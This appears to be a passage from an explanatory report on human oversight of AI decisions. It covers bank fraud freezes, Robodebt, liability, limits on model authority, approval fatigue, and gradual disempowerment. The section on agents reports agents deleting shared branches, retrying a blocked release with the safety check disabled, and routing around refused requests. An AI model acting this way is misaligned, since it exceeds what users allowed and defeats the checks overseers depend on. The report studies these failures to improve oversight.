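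### Explanations when a person made the decision

The right in C-203/22 concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so a bank may owe its customers less information if an analyst properly reviews each freeze before it takes effect.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly closes this gap, because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, an affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, if a loan officer refused an application after seeing a low score from an AI system, the bank would have to explain how much the score mattered and what else the officer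 considered.

The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. Other EU law takes precedence over it, so AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that it matters only where the GDPR provides no such right.

The bank's fraud model is probably not high-risk, so neither law might protect a customer if an analyst approved the freeze. People who claim public benefits are better protected. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes a system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent.

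Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets out. Until then, a company can plausibly argue that it has no high-risk system and so owes nobody an explanation under Article 86.

### Getting the decision changed

When a customer calls the bank to challenge a decision, the reviewer should, under the ICO's draft, look at both the data the model used and any evidence she provides. Spot checks don't meet this duty because the customer must be able to start the review herself.

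The bank has to respond without undue delay and within a month, though it can take two more months for complex requests. A month is too long for someone whose rent is due on Monday. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, British ministers could make regulations about when organisations must provide each safeguard, and frozen bank accounts would be a good place to start. In the meantime, the bank should set its own deadline based on when the harm will occur.

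As well as lifting the freeze, the bank needs to correct its record of her phone, or her next large payment may trigger another freeze. If it has told other companies that she was using a new phone, it must normally tell them about the correction too. It should also remove the case from its list of suspected frauds, or the next version of the model may be trained on the mistake.

Successful challenges can help people who never complain. Suppose 300 customers challenge their freezes in a month and reviewers lift 240 of them. If 90 of those 240 customers had just updated their phones, the bank has found a fault that is probably affecting other customers too. The 80% success rate can't be applied to all freezes, because innocent customers are more likely to call.

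Organisations often neglect these duties. The ICO's inquiry into recruitment tools found that employers didn't consistently make sure candidates could challenge decisions, according to a summary on Mondaq. Complaining to the regulator may not help much. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that the ICO faced a threat of legal action over claims that it had ignored thousands of complaints. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, and it is too early to tell whether it will do better. British bank customers can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can order a bank to compensate them for losses and distress.

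Suppose the landlord gives the flat to someone else, and the customer spends €600 on temporary accommodation and €40 on a late-payment fee. To claim compensation under the GDPR, she must show that the bank breached it and that the breach caused her damage. The Court of Justice decided in 2023 that a breach alone isn't enough, but that the damage doesn't have to be serious. She has a reasonable case because the bank held inaccurate data about her. An equally innocent customer who really had bought a new phone might have no claim under data protection law if the bank had a valid exception for its automatic freezes and provided the safeguards.

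The bank could close that gap voluntarily by paying €50 for each of the 3,600 wrongful freezes that the model makes in a year without review. This would cost €180,000 a year, and customers with larger losses could still claim them.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed at all of these steps. Centrelink, the government welfare agency, piloted the automated system in 2015 and introduced it nationwide in 2016. The system compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported to Centrelink with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't provide other evidence, it divided the annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

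Averaging works for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when they received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Their income for the year was A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system would conclude that they had been entitled to only A$50 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. It would demand A$5,850 (13 × A$450) from someone who had reported everything correctly. (These benefit rates are simplified.)

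Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a mismatch would usually ask the employer for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to prove that they didn't owe the money, sometimes by finding payslips several years old. Letters went to old addresses, and the first ones left out the number of the dedicated helpline. Some people learned of a debt only when the government took their tax refund. Centrelink went from reviewing about 20,000 mismatches a year to starting about that many reviews each week.

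People challenged their debts early, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging didn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

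Victoria Legal Aid then took cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded in one of them, brought by Deanna Amato, that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Days earlier, it had announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis alone. A class action followed, and the government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 noted that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government cancelled the debts and refunded the money.

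A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't comply with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet left this out. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. It heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In a sealed chapter, it referred individuals for possible civil or criminal proceedings.

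The commission's evidence revived the lawsuit, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. That would bring total compensation to A$587 million, in addition to the refunds.

Robodebt's division by 26 wasn't AI, and any official could have checked it by hand, although the scheme is often cited as a warning about AI, like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The more useful lesson is that an agency can go on making the same unlawful decision thousands of times if it treats each successful appeal as a single correction. The bank should stop automatic freezes of a given kind after a set number of similar successful challenges, say ten in a month, until someone has found the cause.

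### Gaps in responsibility

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. We usually hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

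Matthias's argument is strongest for single outcomes. Nobody at the bank could have predicted that a phone update would freeze this customer's account. But the directors can still be responsible for knowingly accepting the model's error rate, and for how the bank treats the people harmed by those errors. The responsibility gap is wider where nobody could have measured the risk beforehand. It doesn't apply to Robodebt, because officials understood how the calculation worked.

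The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described nearly the opposite problem, in which the wrong person takes the blame. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve had stuck open. Much of the blame went to operator error, even though a light on the control panel showed the operators only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve.

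In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator had been watching a video on a phone. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had left one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours. Prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The operator deserved some of the blame, but Uber's managers seem to have shared it.

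### Holding the organisation liable

Many lawyers would say that these gaps are mostly imaginary, because the organisation can be liable. Companies already pay for accidents that no single employee could have prevented. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The UK's data regulator has similarly warned that companies remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

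This is a good way to decide who should pay, but it is less satisfying for establishing who did wrong. Australian taxpayers, including some of Robodebt's victims, financed the compensation for it, and a payment from public funds doesn't by itself lead any official to act differently. Liability also works only if the injured person can prove a claim and thinks it worth making. If the 3,600 wrongful freezes each did €500 of harm but only one customer in ten claimed successfully, the bank would pay €180,000 for €1.8 million of damage.

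In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and nothing has replaced it, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026).

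The new Product Liability Directive remains in place and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them.

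But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could claim, but the bank's customer couldn't recover her €640 because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count as damage either. People who lose a job, a loan or a benefit because of an AI system therefore still depend on data protection, discrimination and contract law, and on their country's negligence law.

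### Do penalties improve oversight?

Bauer's September 2026 paper models how penalties could affect whether companies keep people who can catch an AI system's errors. It covers penalties that companies promise in contracts, not fines from regulators.

Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to produce audits and says that skilled staff check them. The client can't see whether they do. If the firm promises to pay a large sum when an audit turns out to be wrong, the promise is evidence that its checks are real, because a firm without proper checks would have to pay too often. The sum must exceed the client's loss, since some errors will never be proved. In the model, the payment has to be at least this multiple of the loss:

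1 ÷ (θ × (1 − *s*))

Here θ is the basic chance of proving an error, and *s* is the fraction by which that chance falls because the checkers rely on the same underlying AI model that produced the work. If θ is 85% and *s* is 40%, the firm must promise about 1.96 times the loss.

Courts may refuse to enforce such a promise. American courts generally limit agreed damages to a reasonable estimate of the loss. English courts allow more if the clause protects a legitimate interest, and Bauer assumes that they could enforce up to four times the loss to protect human oversight. Bauer also assumes that a court will recognise this interest only where the promise would be large enough to work. Expectations then become self-fulfilling:

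| Multiple that companies expect courts to enforce | Share of cases in which the promise works | Average multiple that courts then enforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1.6 | 8% | 1.23 |
| 2.0 | 46% | 2.38 |
| 3.5 | 100% | 4.00 |

If companies initially expect courts to enforce less than about 1.77 times the actual loss, each round of cases lowers their expectations until courts enforce only the actual loss, and companies can't use any promise to show that their oversight is real. If they start above 1.77, the multiple rises to four. A temporary shock, such as insurers refusing to cover AI errors, could push expectations below 1.77, and they might not recover when the insurance returned.

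A computer has checked the proofs behind the central argument, so the doubts concern its assumptions. The most important assumption is that courts will treat preserving human oversight as a legitimate interest, and Bauer admits that "no decided case supports it". It seems even less likely that a judge would make this depend on whether similar promises work across the market, because judges usually look at the contract in front of them. If they considered only the contract here, the self-fulfilling loop would disappear.

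The figures are also sensitive to assumptions. The limit of four comes from an English case about the interest rate on an overdue loan, not oversight. Lowering the limit to three raises the tipping point from 1.77 to 2.20. Companies may also be able to avoid the problem by drafting the payment as a price adjustment, which English courts don't review as a penalty. Bauer, who discloses running a compliance firm, calibrated the model using legal sources and assumed values rather than data on how companies behave.

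The simplest conclusion, that a penalty must grow as errors become harder to prove, is the most convincing. The customer whose account was frozen has no such contract with the bank, and the model can't predict whether a larger fine or compensation payment would make the bank's analysts more careful. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors at several banks before and after a change in the penalty and comparing how many the analysts catch.

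## Limiting and withdrawing an AI system's authority

The bank can compensate a customer for a wrongful freeze but leave the model that caused it running. If the same mistake keeps happening, the directors need to limit what the model may do or switch it off. Under Principle 16, people choose whether to delegate, but a bank no longer has that choice if it can't take a decision back from the model, perhaps because nobody has the authority to stop it or because the staff who could do the work without it have left.

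### Limits to set before the model runs

The directors should put the model's authority in writing and forbid anything the document doesn't list. The document for the two-hour freeze described earlier might look like this.

| Control | What the bank could write |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | The model may freeze personal accounts flagged for fraud. It may not close accounts, move money or freeze business accounts. |
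| Limit on each action | A freeze ends after two hours unless an analyst extends it. |
| Limit on the total | The model may freeze 60 accounts a day. After that, an analyst decides. |
| Logs | The system records each score, the data behind it, the model's version and every change of settings. |
| Expiry | The authority ends after six months unless the directors renew it. |
| Suspension | The model stops if certain figures pass set levels. |
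| Person in charge | The head of fraud, or a named deputy at night, can stop the model without asking anyone. |

Software should enforce these limits wherever possible. If the model's login can't close an account, it doesn't matter how anybody interprets the document.

The model would freeze about 32 accounts on an average day, so 60 would suggest a fault or a coordinated attack. If a payroll company changed the format of its payments, a limit of 60 freezes a day would mean the model locked out 60 workers instead of thousands. But if a gang attacked 200 accounts, the same limit would leave 140 of them open. Reaching the limit should therefore alert an analyst who can raise it.

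An expiry date on a model's authority is safer than a review date, because the model stops if the directors forget to renew that authority, whereas it would keep running if they forgot a review.

Suspension triggers need to be numerical, because people who depend on a model will usually find a reason to wait another week. If analysts normally overturn 23% of the model's freezes, they overturn about 37 in a week with 160 freezes, with a standard deviation of √(160 × 0.23 × 0.77), or about 5.3. If a fault raised the share of wrongful freezes from 44% to 70%, and analysts still overturned 40% of the wrongful freezes and 10% of the correct ones, they would overturn about 50 a week.

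| Freezes overturned in a week | False alarms when nothing is wrong | Chance of noticing the fault in a given week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 or more | About once a year | 64% |
| 53 or more | About once a decade | 31% |

The bank could investigate at 48 and suspend the model at 53. Neither threshold helps if the analysts approve everything, so the bank also needs triggers that don't depend on the analysts, such as the ten similar successful challenges a month suggested earlier.

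The head of fraud may hesitate to stop a model that keeps fraud losses down, so a compliance officer should also be able to stop it. Instead of stopping the model entirely, the bank could let it propose freezes but not impose them while someone looks for the fault. The bank should decide in advance who may restore the model's full authority, and on what evidence.

### Agents that take many steps

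The fraud model takes one action on one account at a time. An AI agent given a single instruction takes many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. If the bank told an agent to clear the backlog of fraud alerts, it might do so by investigating the cases or by raising the threshold so that fewer alerts appeared.

Small risks also add up over a long task. If an agent exceeds its authority in one step out of 1,000, the chance that it does so at least once in 200 steps is about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

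Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the AI company's incident log. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. When a user asked it to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a project's code, it issued a command to delete branches on a shared server. An agent told to cancel "my job" picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. When a safety check blocked a software release, an agent tried again with the check switched off. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also disclosed that its agents had treated routine instructions as giving wider permission than anyone intended.

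Limits on single actions aren't enough for agents. An agent that may refund up to €50 per customer could still pay out €20,000 by refunding 400 customers. The bank should also cap the daily total and prevent the agent from changing its own permissions or passing a task to another agent that has wider ones.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. This lets a person check every step, but people soon get used to saying yes. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work.

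Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether people notice the dangerous ones. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

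Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Both are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but neither easily explains why people did worse as the session went on.

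People did much better in a randomised study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In the group asked to approve actions step by step, 34 participants each saw seven actions that went beyond the agent's task, and they approved 40% of them. One likely reason is that these participants saw seven improper requests each, while Anthropic's testers saw one among dozens of ordinary requests. Real work is probably more like the Anthropic test.

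In the study's first sample of 94 people, rules that participants wrote in advance about what the agent could do blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval did (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points). Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Still, people evidently find it hard to foresee what an agent might try. Before the bank's directors adopt a written scope, their staff should test it against a list of improper actions to see which ones it would allow.

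According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent proceed without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that people grant more freedom as they gain experience. Experienced users may have learned when to trust the agent, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may also come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

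Requests for approval can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. An agent at the bank should therefore ask the analyst, "Freeze 340 accounts, including 12 with rent due today?" instead of showing a line of code.

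Refusing an agent's request may not stop it either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. To guard against this, Anthropic's automatic check requires the agent to go back to getting a person's approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends.

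An automatic check can repeat the agent's mistake, although it isn't subject to fatigue. In an earlier test, Anthropic's check let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

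The most promising arrangement for the bank is to have analysts approve an agent's plan, have software block anything outside it, and require analysts' separate approval only for the few steps that could seriously harm a customer. An analyst who sees three requests a day is more likely to read them than one who sees 300. The bank should plant improper requests among the real ones to check whether analysts are reading them.

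### The ICO's position on agents

Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said the autonomy of AI agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The ICO had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections or reached external systems. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* adds that agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors.

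The steps a company must take to comply are less clear. On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document on six themes, including automated decision-making. The document is not binding, but the ICO will use the answers in its guidance and in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. It will take that code into account when it enforces the law.

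Rijo (2026) counts 30 requests in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*. Several concern records, including one for logs that identify which agent did what and reveal any tampering. One way to reveal tampering is to add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone later alters an entry, the codes after it no longer match.

The ICO also asked how logs can support lawful decisions that have several stages, which will be hard to answer. Suppose an agent gathers the evidence on a flagged account, leaves out a call in which the customer explained the payment, and recommends a freeze. An analyst reads everything in the file and approves. The analyst was involved before the decision took effect, but the agent had already selected what the analyst would see. A log of the approval alone would not show this, so the log should also list what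 the agent found and left out.

### Losing the skill to take over

A person who can stop the model also needs people who can do its work. The best-known evidence that people may lose this skill is the 2025 study of bowel examinations by Budzyń and colleagues, mentioned earlier. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. It compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

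The doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But the patients in the two periods were different people, and the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. The centres also carried out far more examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Three months is a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which might be easier to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and later test both groups without it.

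If the success rate of the bank's analysts fell by the same proportion (about 21%), they would miss about 1,850 frauds a year when working alone, instead of 1,000. Some loss of skill is likely, because analysts who see only the 8,100 accounts the model picks get no practice with the other 41,900.

### Keeping a fallback at the bank

Handling all 50,000 flagged accounts by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take 13 people, and the bank now employs two reviewers. The head of fraud has formal authority to switch off the model at any time, but nobody would be available to check most of the flagged accounts the next morning.

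The bank has several ways to prepare, at the earlier price of €40 for an hour of casework.

| Fallback | Extra cost a year | Ready within | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employ 11 more analysts | €594,000 | Minutes | They have little to do while the model works |
| Train 11 people from other teams, who handle cases one day a month | About €32,000 | A day | Their own teams lose them while the model is off |
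| Hire contractors once the model has stopped | None until then | Weeks | They don't know the bank or its customers |
| Return to an older version of the model | Little | Minutes | It may have the same fault |
| Have the two reviewers check only the riskiest flags, chosen by a simple rule | Little | Minutes | They can check 36 of the day's 200 |

To choose between them, the bank needs to know what a day without the model would cost. A typical day's 200 flags include 20 frauds. At the error rates from the bank's test, 13 analysts would miss four frauds and wrongly freeze 18 accounts. A missed fraud costs €2,000 and a wrongful freeze costs €500, so the day's errors would cost €17,000. If the two reviewers instead checked 36 flags at random and left the other accounts open, they would miss about 17 frauds and wrongly freeze three accounts, which would cost about €36,000.

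A full team therefore saves about €19,000 for each day the model is off. Employing 11 extra analysts all year would pay for itself only if the model were off for at least 32 working days. Training people from other teams would pay for itself after about two such days, including the cost of their time away from other work. This estimate optimistically assumes that people who handle cases once a month do as well as full-time analysts. Even if they caught only half as many frauds, training them would still be much cheaper than employing the extra analysts.

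The bank would do best to combine the options. The two reviewers could check the riskiest flags for the first few hours while the reserve team gathered. The older model could help if the fault were in the latest update, but not if a court had ruled that the bank may not freeze accounts automatically. Twice a year, the bank should switch off the model for a day without warning the reserve team. The bank would learn how long the handover takes and how many planted frauds the team catches, and the head of fraud would get practice in stopping the model before an emergency.

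### Giving up control without deciding to

A reserve team that can check for fraud without the AI model costs money every year and may never be needed. Suppose ten banks each keep one, and then one bank disbands its team and lowers its fees. The others follow, because customers notice the lower fees but not the missing team. After some years, a regulator finds a serious fault in a model that all ten use. It could order them to switch the model off, but then hardly anyone would be checking for fraud. Each bank's decision was sensible on its own, but together they made it impractical to withdraw the model, which none of the banks had intended.

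Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people influence through bargaining, striking, voting and refusing. If AI systems do most of this work more cheaply, companies and governments need people less, and people lose much of that influence.

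Competition then discourages companies and states from holding back. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that slows its companies down falls behind its rivals. A change in one area also adds to the pressure in others. For example, companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that permit more of it. The argument doesn't depend on an AI system seeking power, or on there being a moment when people could see what was happening and resist. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be permanent.

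Critics can point out that governments already stop this kind of race. Without regulation, banks would compete by holding less capital, so the law sets a minimum. The law could also require banks to show each year that they can operate without their AI models. This objection is strong where one regulator covers all the competitors, but weaker when they are in different countries. It also assumes that governments will remain willing to act for people whose work and taxes they no longer need.

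Another objection is that AI systems that faithfully served their users would warn them of such a loss and help them prevent it, perhaps by making agreements much easier to negotiate and enforce. But a warning doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Even if an AI adviser explained the whole problem to a bank's director, the bank would still lose customers if it were the only one to keep its reserve team.

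People have also long depended on machines without losing political power. Modern cities can't do without electricity, yet their residents still elect mayors. The comparison is less reassuring about influence than about dependence, because electricity doesn't make decisions and power companies still need workers and customers.

The argument is most convincing for a single industry, where the steps are ordinary and each has happened before with other kinds of spare capacity. It is more speculative about a permanent loss of control, which requires every country's laws, voters and courts to fail at the same time. Nobody has good measurements of how far the process has gone. One useful measure would be the share of important services that could run for a week without AI. Data protection law is unlikely to help, since it mainly concerns what organisations do with individuals' data. The ICO explicitly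 left "collective disempowerment" out of its report on agents.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

Some governments now treat the loss of human control as an urgent problem. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree, as a core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

Burnham was relying on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by de Zoete and Burnikell, who direct the institute, the government's AI research body. The institute believes AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it is "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the institute's view that current safety techniques have "significant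 limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute is particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, and thinks this has come much closer in recent months.

Part of the evidence is the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete by itself. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute had found this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the earlier rate and more than fivefold at the later one. These figures are good evidence of rapidly growing ability in one field, but they don't measure how well people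 can control the systems, which is partly why the institute is so uncertain.

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
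- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first guardrail is more demanding than principle 16, which would let people delegate a decision and never check on it again. But none of the four guardrails mentions keeping people who can do the work after someone intervenes. If the finished compact also omits this, a country could comply even if its banks could not operate without their AI models.

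The compact may also lack the support of the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham wants leaders to sign the compact at their summit in November 2027, but has acknowledged that the world can't wait until then to act.
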